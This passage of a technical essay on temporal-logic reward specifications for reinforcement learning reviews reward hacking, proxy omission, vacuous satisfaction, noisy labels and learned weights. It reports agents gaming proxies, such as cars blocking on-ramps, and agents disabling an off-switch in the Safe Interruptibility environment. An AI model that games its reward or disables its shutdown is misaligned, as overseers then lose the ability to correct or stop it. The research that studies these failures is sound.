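The last requirement is too strict to be a practical test. If the author writes 1.01 instead of 1, some mixtures change order, but their true scores differ by less than 0.1. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability far from guarantees hacking, and suggest ignoring reversals below some size, which the designer would also have to choose.

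### Does the theorem cover graded formulas?

Skalse and colleagues prove their theorem for rewards that depend only on the current state and action, while a formula's value depends on the whole trace. A reward machine resolves this mismatch because its states summarise the history, as *RM-VLM* (2026) puts it. On the product of environment and machine, the formula's expected value is a weighted sum of visit frequencies, so the theorem applies. If the environment is finite, this covers weighted sums of clauses and discounted LTL with a single discount rate.

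Comparing two discount factors is harder, because the theorem assumes that both rewards share one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a new proof that does not rely on weighted sums. The proof needs only the fact that a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. This is true at any fixed discount factor, so the proof should extend to rewards with different discount factors, although the paper doesn't discuss this case.

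The coin-toss argument rests on even weaker assumptions. It requires only that a coin toss between two policies is worth the average of their values, and that a best and a worst policy exist. The expected grade of a trace meets the first condition under any graded semantics, including robustness and formulas with several discount rates. The theorem therefore still applies to agents with unlimited memory when the objective is written as a formula. The proof would not apply if the designer scored each policy by its worst trace, because a coin toss would then be worth the lower of the two values.

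The question seems open for agents with limited memory when the formula has no finite reward machine, and for continuous environments, where signal temporal logic is mostly used. Both papers consider only finite environments. The reward machines that Bozkurt and colleagues build for signal temporal logic add another difficulty because they discount future rewards by 1 − r in accepting locations and by 1 − r² elsewhere. Two formulas with different accepting locations therefore discount the same run differently.

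### Hacking relative to a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider unhackability too restrictive to be useful, and propose a definition of hacking based on how designers come to trust a proxy. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if its rewards correlate with the true rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if an agent optimised for the proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy.

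They tested this in four realistic simulations and a small grid world. In the traffic simulation the proxy was average speed and the true objective was short commutes, and the two correlate in normal traffic. The optimised cars blocked the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps never got anywhere. The table gives median true returns, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

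| Task | Proxy | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | ignores political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose | cost of insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | a small reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | tomatoes that look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

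The penalty in the last column grows as the agent's visit frequencies move away from those of the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the best true return, but a designer could not normally identify that strength. Their theory recommends a strength proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the agent against the worst reward that has correlation r with the proxy. This improves worst-case returns, but they say there is no principled way to choose r. They used a grid search and chose values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

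For a graded formula, r also depends on how the reward machine distributes reward over time. A delivery at step 4 is worth 0.9⁴ whether the machine gives a reward of 1 at that step or 0.1 at every step from then on. The two machines rank all policies identically, but their rewards can correlate differently with the same true reward.

An insensitivity range protects against hacking in this sense if the true objective differs from the written one only in a constant within the range. A fully optimised agent then has the best possible true return, which can't be lower than the base policy's. But the proxies in the table had worse faults than a wrong constant. According to Liu and colleagues, the pandemic proxy gave infections a weight of 10, lighter restrictions 0.1 and smooth changes 0.01, while the true reward also gave political cost a weight of 10. A larger weight on lighter restrictions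 might partly make up for the omission, but none of the proxy's three terms measures political cost.

### Stable and wrong

A specification can be completely insensitive to its constants and still be wrong. Suppose a cleaning robot can cover a patch of dirt in two steps or deliver it to the bin in six, and its specification is "eventually no dirt visible" with discount rate λ. Covering is worth λ² and delivering is worth λ⁶, so covering scores higher for every λ between 0 and 1. A designer who tested different values of λ in this range would see the same behaviour each time and might be reassured.

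In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on when maximising a proxy does harm, Neth (2026) treats omitting a feature from the proxy as a different fault from giving it the wrong weight. Neth uses Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's (2020) model, in which the state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited. The true utility depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some of them.

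Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising the proxy in this model drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it, use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy includes, and score higher. The argument does not use the weights, so it holds for all of them.

Adding a third feature to Neth's example illustrates this. Suppose the features x, y and z cannot fall below 0, resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ to be at most 24, and the true utility is x + y + z. The best state has all three at 3, for a utility of 9. Optimizing a proxy that omits z and weights x and y equally gives a true utility of 7.05, or 6.88 if the proxy counts y double. The weights change how resources are split between x and y, but z ends at 0 in both cases.

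Whether this leaves the world worse off depends on where it started. If all three features started at 2, the utility rises from 6 to 7.05, but if they started at 2.5, it falls from 7.5 to 7.05. Neth's condition for harm, Actual Balance, is that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's earlier condition excludes any true utility with a lower limit, including every objective graded from 0 to 1, but Neth's allows such objectives.

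One might object that there is no single true reward for a proxy to miss, especially since the inventors of graded logics call quality subjective. Neth replies that Actual Balance requires only an order of better and worse states, which may be incomplete. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that in the best states at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. It implies that maximising the proxy misses the best outcome, but not that it makes things worse than they are now.

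The result describes where optimisation ends but not how soon it gets there, and an agent that stops early may do a lot of good. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a similar result about ability. A sufficiently limited agent can benefit from a crude proxy, while a sufficiently capable one does worse with it than with no information about the true reward. Neth also considers stopping as soon as things get worse, but points out that this requires knowing whether true utility is rising or falling, which is difficult when some of what matters can't be measured.

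Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also assumes that the proxy always increases with the features it includes, which is not true of every formula. "Delivered within ten minutes" has the value 1 once the robot meets the deadline, so the robot gains nothing by sacrificing omitted features to arrive in nine, though it has no reason to protect them either. Discounting restores the incentive to sacrifice them, because with any λ below 1 an earlier delivery scores higher.

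## What can go wrong that no choice of constants would repair?

If a specification leaves something out, no choice of constants can correct it. But even a formula that covers everything relevant can fail whatever its constants. A clause may have no effect on what the agent does, or the agent's sensors may give false readings.

### Satisfying a clause by avoiding it

A trace satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula holds without one of its clauses being tested. Bacchiani gives an example in FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. The formula includes a clause about a switch, "always, if activated, then eventually reset". One route activates the switch and later resets it, while another never touches it. Both routes take eight moves, reach the goal, satisfy the formula and earn the same return, but the second satisfies the clause only because the switch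 is never activated.

A designer may be happy with an agent that leaves the switch alone, but the agent's perfect record is no evidence that it would reset the switch if a person or a fault activated it later.

Grading can make it more attractive to avoid a clause's condition. Suppose only "eventually reset" has a discount rate λ, and the first route resets the switch three steps after activating it. The clause is worth λ³ on that route and 1 on the other, because a conditional scores 1 wherever its condition is false. So for every λ between 0 and 1, the agent does better by avoiding the switch.

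Robustness can also score a signal that never triggers a rule higher than one that triggers the rule and obeys it. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) extends the definition of vacuity to real-valued signals, such as those in the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". A signal that stays at 0 forever never triggers this rule and has a robustness of 10. A signal that is 0, then −15, then 12 from the second time unit onwards triggers the rule and obeys it, but its robustness is only 2.

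Hardware engineers met this problem long before reinforcement learning adopted temporal logic. Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* quotes the inventors of the first formal check for vacuity, who found that typically about 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

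### Auditing a clause

The usual check makes the formula harder to satisfy and tests whether the same trace still passes. Replacing "reset" with "false", as if resetting were impossible, turns the clause into "always not activated". The route that avoids the switch passes this stronger formula, so it didn't depend on "reset" to pass the original. The other route fails, so it did need the reset. For parts of a formula under an odd number of negations, the replacement that makes the formula harder to satisfy is "true".

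Bacchiani uses this test to define a policy's vacuity score, which is the share of its successful runs in which the audited part was not needed. If a policy satisfies the formula in 80 out of 100 runs and needs the reset in 20 of those 80, its score is 1 − 20/80, or 0.75. The score is undefined for a policy that never satisfies the formula.

The environment may make a high vacuity score unavoidable, so the audit also computes an environmental floor, the lowest vacuity score of any policy that satisfies the formula with at least a chosen probability. If the floor is also 0.75, the agent could not have used the clause more often, but if it is 0, as for the reset in FrozenLake, the agent had an alternative.

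Bacchiani trained agents on three rewards: the environment's own reward, a reward for satisfying the formula at the end of the run, and the same reward with potential-based shaping. The results differed widely between environments:

| Environment | Audited requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | reset the switch after activating it | some successful agents use the clause, others avoid the switch |
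| Taxi | visit a maintenance point after a warning | every agent avoids the warning |
| OfficeWorld, with hazards | stay off the decorations | every agent takes a detour that costs nothing |
| OfficeWorld, with two errands | fetch coffee first, or mail first | each order goes unused in about half the policies, whatever the reward |
| Water Tank | hold a new valve setting for a while | agents trained on the formula always use the clause |
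| Two grids with coloured targets | keep away from bombs, or from a moving enemy | shaping succeeds in 28 of 28 and 11 of 11 runs, the other rewards in none |
| Absent Supervisor | avoid punishable acts when nobody is watching | agents succeed every time with shaping, half the time without it |
| Safe Interruptibility | leave the off-switch working | 47 of 50 agents disable it under the environment's reward, none under the formula |

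FrozenLake is the only case in which equally successful agents used a clause more or less often depending on the reward. On average, the vacuity score was 0.24 higher than that of comparable policies with the plain reward for satisfaction, and 0.17 lower with shaping. These two rewards have the same optimal policies, so the difference must come from how the agents learn, and an insensitivity range would not reveal it.

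The Taxi result is weaker than its classification suggests. Bacchiani classifies it as a case where the environment determines the clause's role, but the criterion for that class accepts either a computed floor or uniform results from trained agents. Five runs with each reward can show that these agents all avoid the warning, but not that every successful agent must avoid it.

The check can also raise false alarms. Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, discuss a traffic light with the requirement "always, if a car arrives, then eventually green". Many lights turn green at regular intervals whether or not a car is waiting. They satisfy the stronger formula "always eventually green", so the check reports that the mention of cars has no effect, even though nothing is wrong with the light. Designers get so many of these reports that some ignore them all.

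Ben-David and Kupferman rank the reports by how likely the stronger formula would be to hold if a coin toss decided every fact at every step. "Always eventually green" would hold with probability 1, so a report that the system satisfies it is unimportant. A report that the system satisfies "never a request" deserves attention, because that formula would hold with probability 0. Real environments are not random in this way, but the ranking needs only the formula, so a designer can apply it before any training.

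### Why deleting the clause proves little

Weakening a clause, training again and comparing the two agents would be a more direct test of whether the clause influenced training. This test can fail even when done correctly, because the two versions of the formula can share a perfect policy, as noted earlier. Bacchiani's proof assumes that every trace that satisfies the strong formula also satisfies the weak one, and that some policy satisfies the strong formula with probability 1. That policy then satisfies the weak formula with probability 1 too, so it is optimal for both.

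In FrozenLake, weakening the reset clause leaves "reach the goal and avoid the holes". Three kinds of route then matter:

| Route | Reward under the full formula | Reward without the reset clause |
|---|---|---|
| avoids the switch | 1 | 1 |
| activates and resets it | 1 | 1 |
| activates and never resets it | 0 | 1 |

If both agents avoid the switch, the designer cannot conclude that the clause is useless, because it still rules out the third route. If one agent avoids the switch and the other activates and resets it, the difference may come only from how ties were broken. Even if an agent takes the third route after retraining, it had no incentive to prefer that route.

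The theorem does not apply when no policy can always satisfy the strong formula. In Safe Interruptibility, for instance, an agent that leaves the off-switch alone reaches the goal only half the time. Discounting does not necessarily fix this. The route that avoids the switch keeps its full value of 1 when "eventually reset" is discounted, so it remains optimal with or without the clause.

Some weakenings fail for simpler reasons, which a program can detect from the formula's syntax. Bacchiani screened 173 published formulas, 149 from a project called DeepLTL and 24 from work on reward machines. They contain 4,526 parts that an experimenter might weaken, and only 631 (14 percent) passed the screen. In 3,482 cases, the change clashed with the change for another part of the same formula. Another common problem, affecting 1,297 parts, was that the whole formula could not hold without them. Bacchiani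 trained no agents on these formulas, so the figures show how often the experiment would be invalid, not how often agents satisfy formulas vacuously.

A valid experiment needs two objectives that do not share an optimal policy. Bacchiani trained 50 agents to visit the activation square and 50 to avoid it, with the same return available to both groups. The statistical distance between the squares the two groups visited was 0.618, compared with 0.026 expected by chance. Agents with opposite instructions should behave differently, so the experiment mainly confirms that the measure works. It does not show how much influence a typical clause has.

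### Putting a price on vacuity

An author can instead write the formula so that vacuous satisfaction scores less. Almagor and Kupferman do this by adding a second clause to their scheduler specification, "not (3/4 × never a request)". If no request ever arrives, "never a request" has the value 1, the quality function reduces it to 3/4, and negation turns that into 1/4. Since "and" takes the minimum, the whole formula then has the value 1/4. If at least one request arrives, the second clause has the value 1 and doesn't affect the result.

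The factor 3/4 is a new free constant. It is harmless for the scheduler because the requests come from outside. Every scheduler scores 1/4 on a trace without requests. The factor matters when the agent controls whether the condition arises.

In FrozenLake, the corresponding clause is "not (c × never activated)". The route that avoids the switch is then worth 1 − c. If the reset always works and nothing is discounted, the other route is worth 1, so the agent uses the switch for any c above 0. But suppose the reset works only with probability q, and the formula fails otherwise. The agent then activates the switch whenever q exceeds 1 − c:

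| Factor c | Value of avoiding the switch | The agent activates it if the reset works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | more than 90 percent of the time |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | more than 50 percent of the time |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | more than 25 percent of the time |

With Almagor and Kupferman's factor, the agent would accept a risk of almost 75 percent of leaving the switch on. The factor also interacts with the discount rate λ. If λ = 0.9 and the reset always works but comes three steps later, using the switch is worth 0.729, so the agent uses it only if c is above 0.271.

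For some clauses, any penalty for vacuous satisfaction is a mistake. A building robot with the rule "if there is a fire, sound the alarm" should satisfy it vacuously for as long as possible. A penalty for never having seen a fire would give the robot an incentive to start one.

Bacchiani recommends tests that force the condition to occur, which avoids this incentive. A designer could also start some training runs with the switch already on. The agent would have to reset it in those runs and could still avoid it in the others. If the agent can find the best action in every situation, any share of such runs above 0 gives the same optimal policy, though the share may affect how fast the agent learns. This works only if the designer can set up the condition safely, which is usually possible in a simulator.

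### When the labels are wrong

A formula's value depends on the world only through the labelling function. If two runs have the same labels at every step, they get the same value under every discount rate, weight and time bound, even if the robot delivered a parcel in one run and only set off the delivery sensor in the other.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how agents behave when they have to guess the labels. In one task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Four cells contain gold and two contain iron pyrite (fool's gold), and the robot estimates a 60 percent chance of gold in one of the pyrite cells. An agent that treated anything it considered at least 50 percent likely as true typically dug in that cell and went straight to the depot.

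A second agent tracked probabilities but treated every dig as independent evidence. At a cell with a 30 percent chance of gold, its confidence that it had found some rose to 51 percent after two digs (1 − 0.7²), although the second dig could not produce anything new, so it kept digging in the same places.

The same two methods failed in other tasks. In a driving task, the agent that rounded its estimates reversed through a junction, where its camera could not see the traffic light. The light was red less than half the time, so the agent recorded no violation. In a cleaning task, each of three chores had a one-in-three chance of being done already. The agent that multiplied probabilities stayed outside the kitchen and grew more confident that the chores were done. Under its method, five steps of waiting raise the estimate for each chore from 33 to 87 percent.

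During training, all these agents received rewards based on the true labels. The errors affected only the agents' records of their own progress, but that was enough to mislead them. If the faulty labels had also determined the reward, fool's gold would have earned the same reward as gold. A robot that could deliver fool's gold sooner than real gold would then have preferred it at every discount rate, just as the cleaning robot preferred covering dirt to delivering it.

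Random errors are less dangerous than errors in a fixed place, such as the pyrite cell, because the agent can seek out that place. If a delivery sensor goes off by mistake in 1 percent of steps, wherever the robot is, it will probably do so at least once in 100 steps. This adds noise to the reward, but an earlier real delivery still has a higher expected value than a later one.

Robot designers increasingly use vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to decide whether a task is complete. *RoboReward* (2026), a study of such models, reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. The study also reports the opposite error, a score of 2 out of 5 for a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

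Wrongly rewarding a failure seems to do more harm than missing a success. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) tested this in a game with a simulated detector that rewarded agents for following instructions. Agents whose detector gave false rewards did worse than agents that received no reward for following instructions. Some of the false rewards occurred because the detector ignored the order of events, and these trapped agents in cycles of useless actions. A temporal formula would enforce the order, but only if the detector for each event is reliable.

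A designer can make a detector stricter. *VLAW* (2026) counts a robot's attempt as successful only if the model's probability for the answer "yes" exceeds 0.8, which greatly reduced false positives compared with asking for a plain yes or no. This threshold gives the labelling function a free constant of its own. In the mining task, any threshold above 60 percent would have excluded the pyrite cell, but also any gold cell the robot was no more confident about.

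Imperfect labels do not always lead to exploitation. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), agents trained only on a model's judgements also improved on the true objective, and their true score did not collapse within the training budget. Better use of uncertain labels also helps. A third agent in Li and colleagues' experiments estimated its progress from the whole history and did about as well as one with the true labels. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), Parac, Nodari and colleagues learned the reward machine itself from noisy labels, and their agents performed about as well as agents with hand-built machines. But Li's agents still trained on true rewards. An agent whose only reward comes from the detector has no other reward signal to correct the detector's errors.

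### Which of these faults can a designer find?

A designer can test named facts and clauses separately, which a reward given as a single number does not allow. Li and colleagues measured their detector's accuracy on each fact and found it unreliable on the ones that mattered, such as whether the car had run a red light. The vacuity test is also mechanical, so it does not depend on people reading formulas correctly.

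A hand-written reward often has this advantage too, because it is a sum of named terms, and a designer can log each term and notice that the agent never received the bonus for resetting the switch. The formula adds a standard way to construct the harder version of each clause. Computing the environmental floor is more demanding, and Bacchiani did it exactly only in small environments. In larger ones, a designer can estimate the vacuity score from sample runs but would need approximate methods for the floor.

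The vacuity test also relies on the labels. If the sensor for "activated" is broken and never fires, the audit will report the reset clause as idle, which may lead the designer to the fault. If the sensor for "reset" fires when no reset has happened, the clause will seem to have been satisfied, and the audit will not reveal the fault.

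## Can the constants be removed, ranked or learned?

Even if the labels are reliable and every clause works as intended, the designer still has to choose the free constants. To avoid that choice, researchers have explored grades that have an order but no size, strict priorities between clauses, and weights learned from people's comparisons. The designer can also take a constant from a measurement, or give a range instead of a single value.

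### Grades without numbers

Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, grade violations without asking the author for any number. Their logic does not measure robustness in the sense of signal temporal logic. Instead it distinguishes five cases of "always p", from best to worst:

1. p holds at every step.
2. p fails, but only finitely often ("eventually always p").
3. p holds infinitely often and also fails infinitely often ("always eventually p").
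4. p holds at least once, but only finitely often ("eventually p").
5. p never holds.

A trace's grade depends on which of four plain LTL formulas it satisfies. The formulas are "always p" and the three in brackets. Each is weaker than the one before it, so a trace satisfies all four, the last three, the last two, only the last, or none. "And" takes the lower of two grades, and "or" takes the higher.

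Tabuada and Neider designed the grades for requirements such as "if the corridor is always clear, the robot always stays in its lane". In plain LTL, a single obstacle makes the first part false and the whole formula true, so the robot may drive anywhere. In robust LTL, the formula gets the top grade only if the second part's grade is at least as high as the first's, so if obstacles appear only finitely often, the robot may leave its lane only finitely often.

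But the logic's grades are coarse. It assigns one lapse the same grade as a million, and it does not grade delay, because "eventually delivered" is still either true or false. The third case also disappears on finite traces, where "eventually always" and "always eventually" mean the same thing.

A harder problem arises when outcomes depend on chance. As *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (2019) points out, there is no distance between rewards that are merely ordered, so an agent cannot simply add or average them. Suppose a robot has to keep a warning light on and can install one of two lamps. The old lamp flickers forever, which is the third grade. The new lamp shines without interruption with probability 0.6 and otherwise never comes on. The better choice depends on the rule for comparing lotteries:

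| Rule | What the author chooses | Better lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with the grades worth 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 | the scale | new (0.6 to 0.5) |
| Average, with the grades worth 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 | the scale | old (0.8 to 0.6) |
| Best grade reached in at least 90 percent of runs | the percentage | old |
| Best grade reached in at least half of runs | the percentage | new |
| At least as high a chance of reaching every grade | nothing | neither |

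Both scales respect the order of the grades, so the logic gives no reason to prefer either. The rules with a percentage use a quantile, which requires only an order. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) recommends quantiles because even experts find supplying numerical rewards burdensome, and notes that Amazon uses the 99.9 percent quantile for its cloud services. But a quantile does not measure how bad the remaining runs are. A plan that is best by this rule at the start may also stop being best partway through, so the designer must decide whether the agent should stick to it.

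*Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (Zimmermann, 2023) extends the five grades to probabilistic systems, with probability thresholds included in the formulas. In one example, if an assumption holds with probability at least 0.9, a guarantee must hold with probability at least 0.95, and both the assumption and the guarantee are graded in the five steps.

The last rule in the table, stochastic dominance, needs no number but often fails to rank two options. The new lamp has a better chance of the top grade, and the old one has a better chance of reaching at least the third, so neither dominates. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2022) accepts any policy that no other policy dominates, so it would accept either lamp. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) considers three versions of dominance, but they coincide when the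 outcomes form a single order, as the five grades do.

Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, look for strategies that improve on the outcome the agent can currently achieve, either with positive probability or with probability 1. The designer needs no weights but has to take an extreme attitude to risk, either accepting a one-in-a-million chance of improvement or rejecting a 99 percent chance.

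### Strict priority

An author who cannot say how much more important one clause is than another may still know which matters more. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith, 2018) includes the example of a home robot that should do the laundry, wash the dishes and cook dinner before its battery dies. Dinner matters most, then the dishes. A lexicographic objective expresses such a ranking directly. The agent maximises the top-ranked clause, uses the second only to break ties, and the third only to break the ties that remain.

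Suppose one plan cooks dinner with probability 0.990 and always finishes the other two chores. In a second plan, the robot stays beside the stove all evening, which raises the probability of dinner to 0.991 but leaves the dishes and laundry undone. The lexicographic robot chooses the second plan. In a weighted sum that gives the other chores 1 point each, dinner would need a weight above 2,000 to justify that choice. Strict priority therefore also sets an extreme exchange rate between dinner and the other chores.

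Exact ties are rare when outcomes depend on chance, so the lower clauses may never have an effect. An agent that learns by trial and error also has to estimate the probabilities. After 1,000 runs of each plan, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.003, three times the difference between the plans' probabilities, so luck could easily determine whether the dishes get washed.

One remedy is to let the agent give up a little on the first clause to do better on the second. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites work on such "relaxed" lexicographic preferences. With an allowance of 0.005, the home robot does all three chores, but the allowance is a new free constant. The allowance can also make the robot's choice depend on options it rejects. Suppose three plans cook dinner with probabilities 0.990, 0.994 and 0.998, and the plans with a lower chance of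 dinner do better on the dishes. The robot considers only plans within 0.005 of the best chance of dinner, so it chooses the second. If the third plan becomes unavailable, the robot switches to the first, which is now within 0.005 of the best.

Strict priority is more useful when the agent can satisfy the first clause outright, because many policies may then tie on it. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2018), in *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, divide a specification into a hard part, which the system must satisfy, and soft rules of the form "always p", which it should satisfy as far as possible. In one example, a museum robot must keep visiting a special exhibition and should never enter the staff office, but the key to the exhibition is in the office. Their method ranks a robot that enters the office once above one that enters it repeatedly.

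One method for combining several soft rules counts how many hold infinitely often, how many hold from some point on, and how many always hold. It compares systems by the first count, then the second, then the third. A system's counts depend on its worst traces, so the method does not compare lotteries.

For two rules this order seems reasonable. It favours a robot that sometimes uses an occupied passage and sometimes crosses the library, though it should do neither, over one that always crosses the library. With ten rules, the same order has stranger consequences:

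| Robot | Rules that hold infinitely often | Rules that hold from some point on | Rules that always hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| breaks each of the ten rules once | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| keeps breaking and keeping all ten | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| keeps nine perfectly, abandons the tenth | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| keeps one perfectly, abandons the other nine | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second robot breaks every rule over and over, yet it ranks above the third. Comparing the counts from right to left instead puts the last robot above the first, so abandoning nine rules forever counts as better than breaking each of the ten once. Dimitrova and colleagues write that the best order usually depends on the application. Simple counting treats all rules as equally important, though their framework allows priorities or numerical weights.

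### Learning the weights from comparisons

People who cannot supply a weight can often say which of two runs they prefer. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) introduced a version of signal temporal logic with positive weights on the parts of a formula and on the steps in its time windows. It was meant for people who already know their priorities. Karagulle and colleagues later learned these weights from comparisons between runs. Their program tests 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the set that gives the preferred run the higher weighted robustness in the most pairs.

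They tested the method on two simulated driving scenarios, with eight participants in each. Every participant compared 50 pairs of runs, all of which obeyed the traffic rules. The program learned from 35 of the pairs and predicted the other 15, and the researchers repeated this with ten random splits. They compared it with a support vector machine and with the Bradley–Terry model, a common method for learning rewards from comparisons, which here scored a run by a weighted sum of its features. The table shows the share of correct predictions on the 15 test pairs, in percent:

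| Scenario | Learned formula weights | Bradley–Terry | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 77.0 | 75.7 | 76.7 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 91.4 | 88.4 | 88.7 |

The formula predicted preferences about as well as ordinary preference learning, since the differences are small for groups of eight people. It did much better when one run in each pair broke the rules. In a test with one participant's data, it always ranked the lawful run higher, while Bradley–Terry did so 40 percent of the time and the support vector machine 31 percent. The formula's score was perfect because positive weights cannot change the sign of robustness. After the researchers added 50 pairs with a violation to the training data, the other methods reached 87 and 100 percent.

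The method is therefore a form of reward learning with a built-in constraint, but it does not necessarily have fewer parameters. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) use a navigation formula with two "eventually" windows of 11 steps and two "always" windows of 21. The time steps alone have 64 weights, which they learned from five comparisons. Reversing one answer changed the robot's path. They present this as evidence that the method responds to small changes in preference, but it also suggests that five answers do little to determine the weights. More questions would help, although the earlier study found that even 50 could be overwhelming.

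Learned weights cannot make up for a poor formula. In the 2025 paper, the researchers also tried to reproduce the finishing order of Formula 1 races at Monza. They wrote a formula with five clauses, covering such things as starting position, lap times and pit stops, and learned its weights from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races. Counting cars that failed to start or finish, the formula put 85.3 percent of pairs of cars in the right order, both in those races and in the 2025 race. Without the clause on lap times, accuracy rose to 90.2 percent on the training races but fell to 64.7 percent on the 2025 race. Guessing would give 50 percent. The learning procedure also has its own constant, a penalty on large weights, which the researchers set to 0.2.

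The way an author writes a formula also limits what the weights can express. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) considers "x is at least 0 and y is at least 0" with four signals whose values of (x, y) are (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). The weighted robustness is the smaller of w₁x and w₂y, so only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking. As the ratio rises, each of the six pairs of signals changes order once, which allows at most seven of the 24 possible rankings. The paper lists seven, but two pairs change order at the same ratio, so the correct number is six.

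Joining the formula to itself with "or" leaves its meaning unchanged but gives each copy its own weights, which makes all 24 rankings possible. Joining it to itself with "and" also adds weights but allows no new rankings. Two authors could therefore write equivalent formulas and ask the same person the same questions, yet end up with systems that can learn different preferences.

All these studies compared single runs, which reveals only an order of preference. Suppose somebody prefers run C to run B and run B to run A. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 for A, B and C fit these answers, but so do scores of 1, 2 and 9. A coin toss between A and C has an expected score of 2 under the first set, the same as getting B for certain, but 5 under the second. As in the example of the two lamps, the person's answers leave the gaps between the scores open, so the form of the formula determines them. Asking people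 to compare lotteries would address this, but none of these studies did.

A program could also learn the formula itself. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) does this by asking questions that distinguish between the remaining candidate formulas, but leaves a study with human users and noisy answers to future work.

### Constants taken from measurements

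A discount rate has a factual meaning if it represents the risk that the robot breaks down. If the robot fails with probability μ at each step, whatever it does, and λ = 1 − μ, then the value of "eventually delivered" is exactly the probability that the robot survives long enough to deliver. An engineer can therefore calculate λ from maintenance records.

The measured rate may not make the robot hurry as much as the designer needs, however. If a robot runs for 1,000 hours between failures on average and takes one step per second, λ is about 0.9999997. A delay of ten minutes then lowers the value of a delivery by less than 0.02 percent, which gives the robot almost no reason to hurry. Dropping the discount, for instance by maximising average reward, would remove even that small incentive. The calculation is also wrong if some routes wear the robot out faster than others. In that case the breakdowns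 belong in the model of the environment, and discounting for them as well would count them twice.

Delay may matter because customers leave. Suppose records show that they wait ten minutes on average. A courier can arrive after nine minutes for certain, or take a route that requires one minute or 17 with equal probability. The chance of finding the customer there depends on how waiting times vary around the average:

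| How long customers wait | Certain arrival at 9 minutes | Even chance of 1 or 17 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| equally likely to leave in any minute, however long they have waited | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| any time from 0 to 20 minutes, equally likely | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| exactly ten minutes | 1 | 0.5 |

Only the first row corresponds to a constant discount rate. An author with good records can use the measured curve instead of making up a number. The author still has to decide whether it matters only that the customer is still there, since a customer who has waited nine minutes may be annoyed.

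### Choosing for the worst case

If the facts do not settle a number, the designer can choose the policy whose worst result is best. Almagor and Kupferman discuss this for chance events in their example of the electric car, where replacing the battery at step t of a k-step trip scores t/k. The length of the trip is a fact, but the author still chooses whether to judge the controller by its worst trip or its average one. With ten steps and a 0.3 probability of a charging station at each, the two criteria lead to very different controllers:

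| Controller | Guaranteed score | Average score | Trips that score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses the first station | 0.1 | 0.32 | none |
| skips stations before step 7 | 0 | 0.64 | 21 percent |

Almagor and Kupferman also show how to maximise the average while keeping the score above a minimum with probability 1. That compromise changes nothing in this example, because the controller can meet a minimum above 0 only by using the first station.

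A designer can apply the same idea to an uncertain constant. Take the courier robot that can arrive at step 10 for certain or at step 1 or 30 with equal probability, and suppose the designer is sure only that λ lies between 0.94 and 0.99. The robot could maximise its lowest value over the range, or minimise the most it could lose compared with the better route:

| Route | Lowest value | Greatest loss |
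|---|---|---|
| certain | 0.539 | 0.010 |
| gamble | 0.548 | 0.055 |

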